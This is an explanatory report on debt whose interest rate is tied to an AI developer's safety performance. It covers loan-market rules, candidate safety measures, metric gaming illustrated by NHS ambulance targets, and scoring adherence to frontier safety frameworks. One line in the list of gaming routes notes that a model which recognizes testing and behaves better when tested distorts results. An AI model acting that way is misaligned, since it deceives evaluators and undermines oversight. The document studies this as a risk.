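# Performance measures for debt that ties an AI developer's borrowing cost to safety

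## What is safety-linked debt, and what must its performance measure do?

Safety-linked debt is a loan or bond whose interest cost depends on the borrower's AI safety performance. It is a possible instrument, not yet an established one. It is modeled on sustainability-linked debt, where a company pays slightly less interest if it meets a stated target or slightly more if it misses. The target is usually environmental, such as cutting greenhouse gas emissions by a certain year. A safety-linked version would instead use a measure of the borrower's AI systems or of how the borrower manages them. Banks already know how to write most of the rest of the contract, so the main difficulty is choosing the measure.

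The borrowers would be frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each of these three publishes a safety framework, which describes the dangerous capabilities it tests its models for, such as help with hacking or making biological weapons, and what it will do when it finds them. The developer might tighten security around the model, restrict who can use it, or hold back its release. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. A lender can therefore start from written commitments, but they are the developer's own and the developer can change them.

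### How the price of debt moves

A company with a bank loan usually pays a floating rate, made up of a market reference rate, which follows the general cost of money, and a margin. The margin pays the lender for the risk that the borrower fails to repay. A bond is debt that a company sells to investors. It usually pays a fixed rate, called the coupon, until maturity, when the company repays the whole sum. Lenders and investors measure small changes in either rate in basis points, which are hundredths of a percentage point, so a margin of 150 basis points is 1.5 percent a year.

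A price adjustment changes the margin or the coupon when the borrower meets or misses a target. Suppose a developer has drawn 1 billion dollars under a loan, and the contract lowers the margin by 5 basis points (0.05 percentage points) if the developer meets a safety target. Meeting the target saves the developer 500,000 dollars a year. If the contract also adds 5 basis points after a miss, the difference between meeting and missing the target is 1 million dollars a year. Many corporate loans are credit lines that the borrower may never draw on, and a lower margin on an undrawn line saves little or nothing.

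Bankers call this device a margin ratchet when it is part of a loan. Bonds usually use a coupon step-up, which raises the interest rate if the borrower misses a target.

A covenant is a much stronger tool. It is a promise in the debt contract whose breach gives the lender rights beyond a change in price, such as the right to demand early repayment. Sustainability terms mostly don't give lenders such rights. According to Pinsent Masons' *Sustainability-linked loans provisions updated by the LMA* (2026), the loan market's model clauses of August 2026 state that breaking a sustainability provision is not by itself an event of default, the trigger for a lender's harshest remedies. Slaughter and May wrote in *2025 updates to the Sustainability-Linked Loan Principles* (2025) that it knew of no UK or European loan of this type in which a missed target did anything except change the margin. Giving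 a lender the right to demand repayment after a reckless model release would therefore require a different kind of contract.

### What the loan market requires of a measure

The Loan Market Association (LMA), the trade body for lenders in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, publishes the main rules together with its American and Asia-Pacific counterparts. The rules are voluntary. The current edition, LMA's *Sustainability-Linked Loan Principles* (2025), dates from March 2025 and has five core components:

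1. selection of key performance indicators (KPIs), the quantities that the contract measures;
2. calibration of targets, the values that each KPI must reach by a stated date;
3. loan characteristics, chiefly the price adjustment;
4. reporting;
5. verification.

In this edition, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The main requirement is that a KPI be material to the borrower's core sustainability and business strategy and address the relevant environmental, social and governance (ESG) challenges of its industry. A list of criteria follows. The International Capital Market Association's *Sustainability-Linked Bond Principles* (2024) contains a near-identical list for the bond market, but only as a recommendation.

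| The KPI is to be | Loans (LMA) | Bonds (ICMA) |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant, core and material to the overall business, with high strategic significance | Mandatory | Recommended |
| Consistent with the borrower's sustainability strategy | Mandatory | Recommended |
| Measurable or quantifiable by a consistent method | Mandatory | Recommended |
| Externally verifiable | Mandatory "where feasible" | Recommended |
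| Comparable with a benchmark | Mandatory, with an external reference "where possible" | Recommended, with an external reference "as much as possible" |
| Under management's control | Not on the list | Recommended |

The borrower must also define the KPI clearly, including its scope, its method of calculation and its baseline.

Targets must be ambitious, which for LMA means a material improvement beyond both "business as usual" and what regulators already require. LMA's *Guidance on Sustainability-Linked Loan Principles* (2025) extends the comparison to legal requirements that will take effect during the life of the loan. An AI developer therefore cannot earn a discount for publishing a safety framework or reporting serious incidents where a statute requires it, and each new law leaves fewer targets that qualify.

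The LMA recommends basing a target on at least three years of the borrower's own figures where feasible, though a borrower without them can still get a loan. A frontier AI developer may well have replaced both its models and its tests in that time, which leaves the lender without much of a baseline for judging whether a target is ambitious. A target also has to be one that borrowers sometimes miss, because a safety target that every developer meets every year would give lenders no information. The UK-based Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB) says in *Governance of sustainability-linked products* (2025) that if targets are ambitious, missing them has to become a normal part of the market.

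The rules for the loan itself are loose. The margin usually falls when the borrower meets the target and rises when it does not, and the parties may agree on a neutral band in between where the margin stays the same. The principles set no minimum size for the adjustment.

The reporting rules are stricter. At least once a year, the borrower must give its lenders current KPI figures and a statement of its performance against the target, with a verification report attached. The LMA recommends publishing this information but lets the borrower report privately where publication is not feasible. A developer would probably want to report test results on biological weapons privately, and lenders might want that too.

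After signing, an independent, qualified reviewer, such as an auditor or a specialist consultant, must verify performance for every period that could change the price. The reviewer may give limited assurance, meaning roughly that it found nothing to suggest the figure was wrong, or reasonable assurance, which takes more work and supports a positive opinion. Slaughter and May noted that these rules are not fully consistent, because a KPI need only be verifiable "where feasible" but someone must verify every target. The firm expects this to matter little in practice because most sustainability figures increasingly face outside assurance. That reasoning does not apply to AI safety, where the evidence may be an internal test on an unreleased model, so the rules are best read as requiring every safety KPI to be externally verifiable.

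Bond investors are many and scattered, so ICMA asks bond issuers to publish the KPI figures and their verification, whereas a loan borrower can share them with its lenders alone. The rules for both markets recommend a review of the KPI and target before the deal closes, but FMSB describes this review as expected for bonds and unusual for loans. ICMA also says explicitly that the KPI should be within management's control. This criterion is useful for AI because a developer controls how it tests a model but has much less control over what millions of users do with it afterwards.

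ICMA also keeps a registry of illustrative KPIs, a spreadsheet with more than 450 examples according to CMS's *Industry standards and relevant publications* (2025). Cuatrecasas' *Updates to the Sustainability-Linked Bond Principles and Illustrative KPIs Registry* (2024) lists technology among the registry's sectors and explains how the examples are graded. A core KPI is mature and broad enough to use alone. A secondary KPI has important limitations, and a borrower should use it only as part of a group equivalent to a core KPI. By that standard, most candidate measures for AI safety would start out as secondary.

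### Does AI safety qualify for the label?

The loan principles do not mention AI, but they allow a KPI to address social or governance challenges as well as environmental ones, and FMSB treats "sustainability" and "ESG" as interchangeable. AI safety could reasonably count as both social and governance, because harm to the public from a model is a social matter and a developer's procedure for holding back a risky release is a governance matter.

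The materiality test favors safety-linked debt. LMA allows materiality to be judged by an issue's effect on the borrower's business or by the borrower's effect on society. A serious accident could drive away a frontier developer's customers and bring lawsuits, and it is hard to think of another issue on which such a company's decisions could affect more people. LMA also sets no minimum ESG record and excludes no industry. KPIs outside the usual categories have some precedent. CMS's *Other KPIs* (2025) mentions bonds with KPIs that have no environmental or social objective, such as one based on an outside rating of the issuer's corporate responsibility.

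Climate KPIs are the norm in the market, however. CMS studied more than 200 sustainability-linked bonds issued in Europe and Japan from 2020 to 2024, and its *Green KPIs* (2025) reports that over three quarters of them used a KPI on greenhouse gas emissions. Those borrowers could all calculate their emissions by one published standard, the Greenhouse Gas Protocol. When LMA updated its guidance in November 2026, the new question it announced on its *Sustainable Lending* page was about KPIs for decarbonisation. Lenders also have their own views on what qualifies, and Slaughter and May's *A Borrower's Guide to Sustainability-Linked Loan Terms* (2023) describes cases in which some lenders would accept a loan as sustainability-linked and others would not. The KPI also has to match the borrower's wider sustainability strategy, so a developer whose strategy covers only electricity and water would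 first have to add safety to it.

So the label looks attainable, though some banks would probably refuse it. A developer could also seek the same label with a target for its data centres' emissions, which would be far easier to measure. The rules would give it no reason to choose a safety target instead, unless lenders argued that emissions were not the core issue.

However, a deal does not need the label. The principles govern only what the parties may call a loan, so any lender and borrower can agree that the margin falls by 5 basis points when an auditor confirms some fact about AI safety, and call the result an ordinary loan. They would give up the reputational benefit of the label. The danger is that an unlabelled deal also escapes the minimum standards, so it can have a trivial target and no verifier. The KPI criteria are still worth keeping, because a lender needs a material and checkable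 number whatever the loan is called.

The label rules allow one structure that might suit a field with immature measures, the "sleeping" loan, in which the parties sign first and agree on KPIs and targets later. The LMA gives them at most 12 months, and nobody may call the loan sustainability-linked in the meantime. Pinsent Masons reports that the August 2026 model clauses include standard wording for sleeping loans, but one of the firm's lawyers warns that some market participants may stay wary because nobody can assess the loan's credentials until the KPIs and targets are set.

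### Five candidate measures

A lender's first concern is whether the borrower can deliver the result. Some of the debt behind AI data centres may be owed by a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), a company that exists to hold one set of assets and the debt that paid for them. An SPV that owns buildings and chips does not train models. LMA accepts that a group-wide strategy will probably cover a borrowing subsidiary, but tells the parties to check.

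The most natural candidate for a performance measure is whether the developer follows its own safety framework, because the commitments already exist and are plainly part of the company's strategy. The lender would need to know whether they are specific enough for an outsider to judge whether the developer kept them. It would also need to know what happens if the developer rewrites the framework during a five-year loan. For sustainability targets, FMSB says that an amendment should not leave the target less ambitious than the original.

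Incident counts are less objective than they look, because a lender would have to ask what qualifies as an incident, who finds it and who decides to report it. A low count can mean that the model is safe or that the developer does not look very hard for incidents. The count also has to be adjusted for usage, since a model with ten times the users will presumably produce more incidents at the same level of safety.

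If the measure uses test results on the developer's models, the lender would want to know who ran the test, which version of the model was tested, and whether the same test would be meaningful for next year's model. It is also not obvious whether a higher score is an improvement. A high score on a test of hacking skill shows that a model is capable, but whether that is a safety failure depends on the safeguards around the model. Developers could also train their models for the test, which is one form of gaming. Gaming means improving a reported KPI without improving the safety it stands for.

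If outside bodies provided ratings and audits, the lender would not have to judge the technical evidence. LMA already permits an ESG rating as a KPI and waives further verification if the rating is independent. It warns that methods differ between agencies and change over time, so a borrower's rating can change when the borrower's conduct has not. A lender to an AI developer would have the same worry, and would also need to find out what access the rater had and who paid for the work.

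The closest parallel to spending on safety research is "green" capital expenditure, which LMA accepts as a "means oriented" KPI, one that measures effort rather than outcome. LMA cautions that such spending does not guarantee that a business decarbonises, and that there is no globally consistent definition of "green". Both cautions apply to safety research. Before setting a target, the lender and the developer would have to agree on which salaries and how much of the computing bill count as safety spending.

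## Why do measures fail once money depends on them?

All five candidate measures are proxies for safety. A proxy can work well as long as nobody has a reason to manipulate it. A loan discount that depends on the proxy gives the developer a reason, and the developer may find ways to improve the number without improving safety.

This is Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. The more familiar wording, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies the law to AI benchmarks: once developers train on data that includes the test questions, or publish only their better results, the score increasingly reflects these practices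 instead of the model's ability.

### Four ways a proxy comes apart from its goal

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If a score is true quality plus some error, picking the highest scores also favors large errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. If true quality and error follow bell curves of equal width, a developer that scores 10 points above the mean is, on average, only 5 points above it in true quality. A lender that gives its best rate to the top scorer among ten developers will therefore tend to overestimate how safe that developer is. This is the easiest variant to handle, because a lender that knows how noisy the test is can discount high scores accordingly.

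Extremal Goodhart occurs when the relationship between a measure and its target holds in the ordinary range but fails outside it, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds above its design limit. Among ordinary models, those that refuse dangerous requests more often may be safer, but a model that refuses almost everything may just send its users to a less careful competitor.

In causal Goodhart, someone intervenes on the measure, or on something linked to it, and the intervention breaks the link with the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a hypothetical chatbot whose longer answers tend to be better because informative answers run longer. Selecting for length then produces longer answers that are no better. Similarly, careful safety teams may write long test reports, but ordering every team to write long reports does not make their testing more careful.

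Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with goals of its own. In the usual example, which may be apocryphal, British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Similarly, a developer that pays less interest when it reports fewer incidents may make it harder for its staff to report them.

Safety-linked debt belongs mainly under this last heading, because the lender creates the incentive and the borrower, which also wants to release models quickly and borrow cheaply, decides how to respond. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that the party responding to the incentive can use any of the other mechanisms. For example, a developer could exploit noise by running an unreliable test ten times and reporting the best result.

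### Paying for one task out of several

A measure can do harm even if the borrower reports every figure honestly. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model an agent who divides effort among several tasks while the principal, the party who pays, can measure only some of them. Their main example is a schoolteacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. The tests cover basic skills but not qualities such as curiosity and creative thinking, so the bonus leads the teacher to spend less time on those qualities.

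In the version with one measured and one unmeasured task, the best rate of reward for the measured task is proportional to

B₁ − k × B₂

where B₁ is the value of a little more measured work, B₂ is the value of a little more unmeasured work, and k is the amount of unmeasured work that each extra unit of measured work displaces. If the two kinds of work are equally valuable and displace each other one for one, the best reward is zero. If measured work makes the unmeasured work easier, k is negative and the reward should be larger. A noisy measure reduces the best reward further when the agent dislikes risk.

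Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a stronger result, using the example of a builder renovating a house. The owner can see whether the builder finishes on time but cannot measure attention to detail, without which the job is worth nothing. The best contract is then a fixed price with no bonus for punctuality, even if the builder does not mind risk. The proof assumes that the builder would do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. This seems fair for frontier developers, which already do some safety work for their own reasons.

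Suppose a developer divides 100 units of effort between a measured safety task, such as improving its results on a standard test, and an unmeasured one, such as investigating odd model behavior that no test covers. The benefit of each task is the square root of the effort spent on it, so each additional unit of effort adds less than the one before. With a 50/50 split, each task yields 7.07, for a total of 14.14. If a lender then rewards results on the measured task and the developer moves to an 80/20 split, the measured benefit rises to 8.94 and the unmeasured benefit falls to 4.47, for a total of 13.42. The lender would be rewarding a 26 percent improvement in the measured task even though the total safety benefit had fallen by 5 percent.

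### Ambulance targets in England

Star ratings in England's National Health Service (NHS) came close to a test of these ideas. From 2001 the government published a rating of zero to three stars for each hospital trust, the local organization that runs NHS hospitals, and from 2002 it rated ambulance trusts too. The rating depended on a few key targets and a longer list of lesser ones, and managers of zero-star trusts risked public shaming and dismissal. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had no star ratings, so Bevan and Hood's *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006) used them as the comparison group in a natural experiment.

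Reported performance in England improved greatly. In March 2003, almost nobody on an English waiting list had waited more than 12 months for a planned hospital admission, compared with 10 percent in Scotland, 16 percent in Wales and 22 percent in Northern Ireland.

The target was for ambulances to reach 75 percent of category A calls, which may be immediately life-threatening, within 8 minutes. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, found that 3 of 32 English trusts met it in 2000–01, before the ratings, and 26 of 31 met it in 2004–05. Wales adopted the same target but reached fewer than 60 percent of these calls in time.

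However, the distribution of response times looked odd. The number of responses should decline fairly smoothly as the minutes pass. In some trusts it rose to a spike at 8 minutes and then dropped sharply. The Commission for Health Improvement, the inspectorate at the time, took the counts between 7 and 8 minutes and used them to predict how many responses should fall between 8 and 9. In most of the suspicious trusts the recorded number lay outside the range that chance would explain. The inspectors concluded that staff in about a third of trusts had "corrected" times to bring them under the limit. (One trust had a spike at every whole minute, but this came from rounding and had nothing to do with the target.)

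The ratings also failed to improve work that they left out. Trusts had no star-rating target for reaching less urgent calls within 8 minutes, and in every year from 2000–01 to 2004–05 only one trust reached 75 percent of them that fast. The multitask model predicts that unmeasured work will be neglected, although here performance on it mostly did not change.

### The trouble with a single pass mark

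Patients' chances of survival improve gradually as ambulances arrive sooner. A Scottish study cited by Bevan and Hamblin found that 6 percent of patients whose hearts stopped outside hospital survived to go home. It estimated that 8 percent would have survived if ambulances had reached them in 8 minutes, and 10 percent in 5 minutes. Under the 8-minute target, however, each response either passed or failed. Inspectors reported a common view among ambulance staff that arriving in 8.01 minutes and saving the patient counted as a failure. Years later, according to Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service*, services were sending several vehicles to the same call to be sure of meeting the limit, and cancelling one in four before it arrived.

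A loan with one target has the same cliff. In the earlier example of a 1-billion-dollar loan, 1 million dollars a year depended on the target. Suppose that target is a safety score of 90. A developer at 89 gains the whole million from one more point. A developer at 60 gains nothing from another 20 points, and a developer at 97 can let its score slip to 90 without losing any of the money. So the incentive to adjust the figure is largest for borrowers who need only a small adjustment, the kind a verifier is most likely to miss. Spreading the same million evenly over the range from 80 to 100 would make each point worth 50,000 dollars.

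Resetting the target every year from the borrower's latest result also gives the borrower a reason to hold back, since a strong result raises the next target. Bevan and Hood describe how Soviet factory directors learned to beat the plan only slightly, because planners based next year's plan on this year's output. The loan market's advice to base targets on the borrower's own past figures gives a developer the same reason to hold back before it signs. A common target for all developers would remove that reason, but some developers would be far above the target and others too far below to reach it.

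### Five routes for gaming a safety measure

The health-service record suggests five ways in which a borrower could game a safety KPI.

1. **Narrowing the definition.** The share of emergency calls that ambulance trusts logged as category A ranged from under 10 percent to over 50 percent. This mostly shows how much room the definition left. Staff at many trusts alleged that colleagues reclassified calls to meet the target, but the inspectors found hard evidence of it only once. Hospitals with a limit on how long patients could wait on trolleys put the trolleys in hallways and called them beds. An AI developer could set the threshold for a "serious" incident so high that almost nothing reaches it.

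2. **Looking less hard.** Nobody systematically audited the data behind the star ratings. The official figures for 2004–05 had 96 percent of emergency patients seen within four hours, yet only 77 percent of patients in a survey said that this had happened to them. A developer could cut back the monitoring that finds misuse of its models, much as an employer with a bonus for low injury rates may leave injuries unrecorded.

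3. **Moving activity outside what is measured.** One major hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. As a result, 25 patients lost their vision over two years, and the true number was probably higher. If a KPI covers only publicly released models, a developer could keep its riskiest model for internal use.

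4. **Timing the observation.** Doctors reported that hospitals drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations during the period in which the government measured emergency waits. A developer could hold back a risky release until just after the reporting date, or test a model before giving it access to new tools. A model that recognizes when it is under test, and behaves better then, produces the same distortion without any help from the developer.

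5. **Influencing the assessor.** Here the evidence is thinner. Bevan and Hood rely mainly on Soviet industry, where supervisors wanted the same good figures as the factories and therefore connived at gaming. They suggest that a suspicious reader could say something similar of the English government, which did little to look for gaming in its own success figures. A developer may have more direct influence if it chooses the verifier, pays the fee and decides what the verifier can see.

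### When an imperfect measure still beats none

England's ambulances probably did get faster. The inspectors estimated that even the most dramatic corrections to recorded response times improved a trust's figure by at most 6 percent, whereas performance had risen by up to 20 percent since 1999. Bevan and Hamblin therefore concluded that the ratings produced substantial real improvement. Three years earlier, Bevan and Hood had written that nobody knew how much of the reported improvement in the NHS was genuine. Some doubt remains, because the 6 percent estimate covers altered times but not any gain from reclassifying calls or starting the clock late.

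Better evidence comes from an outcome that hospitals had no target for. NBER's *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments* explains that, from 2004, English emergency departments had to discharge, admit or transfer 98 percent of patients (later 95 percent) within four hours, and managers could lose their jobs over poor results. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023) used the bunching of waits around the limit to estimate the target's effects. The policy cut waits by 21 minutes for the patients it affected, and deaths among them fell by 14 percent. It also distorted medical decisions, since doctors ordered more treatment and admitted more people. In an article for VoxEU, the economists note that mortality fell most in the groups whose waits fell most, which suggests that shorter waits saved the lives, but they do not claim to have proved this.

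A target that people game can still do a lot of good. Whether a safety-linked loan would do so depends first on where the extra effort comes from. In the worked case, the measured task's 30 extra units came from other safety work. If they had come from the marketing budget, the developer would have put 80 units into the measured task and kept 50 in the unmeasured one, and the total benefit would have risen from 14.14 to about 16. Even with an 80/20 split, the developer would be safer than before if its total safety effort exceeded about 111 units. A lender should therefore prefer a KPI that the developer can improve only by adding to its safety work, or one whose improvement makes the rest of that work easier. A better system for logging model failures might qualify, because researchers can use the logs.

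*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is merely useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The paper proves that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal, and that harm is possible if very large gaps are rare but not negligible. AI safety looks more exposed to this than ambulance services, because a model could score well on every test and still contribute to a catastrophe. This is an argument against paying for ever-higher scores, and it somewhat weakens the case for a sliding scale, though a scale that stops rising at a good standard would address both concerns.

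An interest discount also may not have as much force as a star rating. Bevan and Hamblin attribute the English results largely to reputational damage, and say that the separate effect of threats to managers' jobs needs more research. They cite an experiment with 24 Wisconsin hospitals, where those whose quality scores were made public made significantly greater efforts to improve than those that received their scores privately or not at all. A developer that reports its KPI only to its lenders, as the loan rules allow, would avoid most of that reputational pressure. If the discount is also small, the developer might have little reason either to game the measure or to improve.

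Finally, someone has to keep checking the underlying data. Inspectors identified the Wiltshire ambulance trust as one of the worst offenders for altering response times. Up to three years later, after at least two changes of leadership, auditors found that its control-room staff had manually changed the times of nearly 600 category A calls. Bevan and Hood recommend regular audits of the raw data and some randomness in when and how inspectors look. A lender could write both into a loan contract.

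## Can adherence to a developer's own safety framework be measured for a lender?

A safety framework resembles a contract in some ways. The developer lists things it will do, sometimes with dates, and a lender could easily count how many of them it did. The wording of the commitments and the developer's freedom to change them are harder problems.

### Turning a framework into a checklist

A lender could start from METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares the frameworks that twelve companies had published by December 2025. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, identified nine common elements. All twelve frameworks include safeguards on released models, some form of oversight and a process for updates. Eleven cover the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. Nine describe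 when the company would halt a release, and eight describe when it would halt development. Seven include a commitment to test models in a way that brings out their full abilities.

The lender would extract every sentence in each framework that commits the developer to a specific act by a certain date or after a certain event, then define the evidence that proves the act took place. The table shows this for five duties. Two come from version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in July 2026, two from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model text for a hypothetical developer, and one from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

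| Duty | Source | Evidence | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a Risk Report every 3 to 6 months | Anthropic | Dates of the published reports | Yes |
| Publish a risk analysis within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones | Anthropic | Dated record of the finding, and the published analysis | Only the publication |
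| Repeat the full risk assessment of the most capable released model at least every 6 months, with some exceptions | METR's example | Dated test logs and approvals | No |
| Secure the weights to a named standard before developing a model with a set level of hacking skill | METR's example | Security audit and training records | No |
| Release a model rated "High" only after safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk | OpenAI | The rating, the safeguard tests and the release date | Only the release date, and the rating if OpenAI publishes it |

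The first duty is easy to score, since documents such as Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August are public. To score the others, a verifier would need internal records, and for the last it would also have to decide what "sufficiently" means.

Anthropic has already committed to hire a third party roughly once a year to review whether it followed the main procedural commitments in its safety framework. A lender could ask for a copy of the review. However, the review covers only procedure, so a Risk Report that came out on time but reached the wrong conclusion would still pass.

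### How to score the list

Suppose a framework contains 40 duties and the developer misses two in a year. If every duty counts equally, adherence is 38 out of 40, or 95 percent.

Now suppose that four of the duties, such as testing a model before release and securing its weights, are critical, and each counts ten times as much as an ordinary duty. The total is 36 + (4 × 10) = 76 points. The developer earns 56 points, or 74 percent, if the two missed duties are both critical, and 74 points, or 97 percent, if both are ordinary. With a pass mark of 90 percent, a developer could miss seven ordinary duties and still get its discount, but it would lose the discount if it missed a single critical duty, because its score would fall to 87 percent.

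The parties have to use their judgment to set the weights before they sign. They also have to decide how to count conditional duties that were never triggered. If 15 of the 40 duties were never triggered, counting them as kept gives the unweighted 95 percent, while leaving them out gives 23 out of 25, or 92 percent. Leaving them out is more honest, since the developer did nothing to earn credit for them.

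A developer that missed two critical duties could raise its score from 74 to 83 percent by adding 40 trivial ones, such as holding a monthly safety meeting, to its framework and fulfilling them all. The contract should therefore fix the list of duties as well as the weights.

### Risk indicators and control indicators

The most important duties have the form "if the model can do this, we will have that protection in place." Risk managers measure the two halves separately. A key risk indicator (KRI) is a measurable proxy for the level of risk. For AI, it is usually a test of what the model can do. A key control indicator (KCI) is a measurable proxy for how well the protections work, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. When the KRI reaches its threshold, the KCI must also reach its own threshold.

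METR's example framework pairs a key risk indicator (KRI) threshold with a security requirement, both fairly precise. A model reaches the threshold if it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company must meet a security level, defined by the research organization RAND, that aims to stop most malicious attackers from stealing the model's weights.

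For a loan, the key control indicator (KCI) makes a better key performance indicator than the key risk indicator (KRI), because the developer controls its own security and safeguards. The KRI should only determine when the developer must meet the KCI, since few developers would accept a loan that cost more whenever they built a more capable model.

But the KRI still matters, because a developer that underestimates its model's abilities never triggers the duty. Anthropic has had difficulty with one such threshold, which concerns models that can automate AI research. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but said that ruling this out required more subjective assessments than it would like. The company replaced that threshold later the same month, clarified the new one in April and revised it again in July, when it acknowledged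 that the threshold had been hard to define in practice. A lender would have trouble pricing a loan on a threshold that changed this often.

### How much the frameworks commit companies to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) graded the same twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The researchers, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, took the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Four equally weighted groups of criteria cover identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them and governing the process. The researchers scored each company on each criterion from 0 percent, for no mention, to 100 percent, for an exemplary commitment. Two did the initial scoring and two others reviewed it.

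Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, just ahead of OpenAI with 33. Google DeepMind scored 20 percent, xAI 16, and Cohere was lowest with 8. The median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so many of the gaps come from companies' choices rather than a lack of known methods. The scores are low partly because the benchmark is deliberately demanding. They predate Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in February 2026.

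These grades are based on documents, and Stelling and colleagues point out that a company may do more than it writes down or less than it promises. They add that their criteria mostly reward having a process rather than the quality of that process. A lender that tied interest to this score would largely be rewarding better drafting.

The study is more useful as a warning about adherence scores. Most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development, and a company that says only that it may do something cannot violate its framework by not doing it. All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept.

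Vague frameworks are easier to follow. A developer that keeps 38 of its 40 firm commitments scores 95 percent, while one that keeps all ten of its firm commitments scores 100 percent and borrows more cheaply. Companies can also make their frameworks vaguer after publishing them. Between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" in several commitments and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as a substantial acceleration of AI progress, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate, but replaced this with "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Stelling and colleagues say neither company gave a clear justification, but note that internal practice may not have changed.

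A common checklist for all borrowers would remove most of this advantage. The lender could take METR's nine elements, write one or two firm duties for each, and give no points where a developer had made no such commitment. This would be fairer, but it would no longer strictly measure adherence to the developer's own framework.

### When the developer rewrites the framework

A developer can revise its safety framework many times during the term of a loan. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026.

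Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe this as a commitment to pause. Version 3.0 of the policy (2026), which took effect in February 2026, no longer makes that commitment unilaterally. Anthropic argued that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. It said that if one careful company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

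The policy now commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, and it will delay until its own protections are at least as good. A verifier could hardly score either commitment, because both depend on Anthropic's beliefs about its competitors' unreleased work.

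Anthropic's argument may well be right, but a lender could still be worse off. If a loan signed in 2025 had offered a discount for following the policy "as amended", it would have lost its most important safety term in February 2026 without the lender's consent, and the adherence score would not have changed.

The old pledge also did not determine what Anthropic would do. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The pause would not have raised an adherence score unless one of the conditions about competitors applied, because such a score measures whether a developer kept its promises, which is only part of whether it acted cautiously.

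An earlier and much smaller change supports the opposite point. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and disclosed that it had completed its latest tests three days past the required three-month interval. It then extended the interval to six months. Anthropic explained that the three-month schedule had pushed its teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly, which is a good reason to change it, even though the extension looks like a borrower moving its own target after a miss.

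A loan contract could treat revisions in three ways. The table applies each to a loan signed in early 2024 that was still outstanding in 2026.

| Contract rule | Testing interval, relaxed in October 2024 | Pause pledge, dropped in February 2026 | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the current framework | One miss, then six months | Gone | The borrower can lower its own target |
| Freeze the version at signing | Three months until the loan ends | Stays | The loan rewards outdated methods |
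| Accept only stricter revisions | Three months, since six is looser | Stays | The loan blocks sensible changes and discourages new promises |

Measuring adherence to the version of the framework currently in force is the cheapest rule to administer, and it never forces the developer to run obsolete tests. But it gives the developer control of the measure, so it's hard to see what the lender would be paying for.

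Freezing the framework in the contract protects the lender, but the frozen version becomes outdated. The first version of Anthropic's policy included a sixfold safety margin between a model's current training scale and the scale at which it might become dangerous. Anthropic later decided that the science of testing was too immature to say what the margin should be. A frozen contract would have required it to keep producing numbers it did not trust. This problem is modest for a loan of one or two years but large for a ten-year bond.

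As a compromise, a lender could accept only stricter revisions, but someone would have to decide what counts as stricter. In version 3.4, Anthropic reduced the number of employees who must receive fully unredacted Risk Reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200. It also promised to disclose the existence of every redaction in the public report. A lender that compared duties one by one would reject the first change and accept the second, and would end up with a framework that nobody at Anthropic was using. This rule would also bind the developer to every new promise for the life of the loan, giving it a reason to hold back, as the Soviet factory directors did.

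The third rule is still the best of the three if it covers only a few duties. The lender could also let the developer replace a duty when an independent reviewer agrees that the new one protects at least as well. This exception would have allowed better tests every six months, but probably not the removal of the pause pledge.

### Could an outsider have scored the disputed cases?

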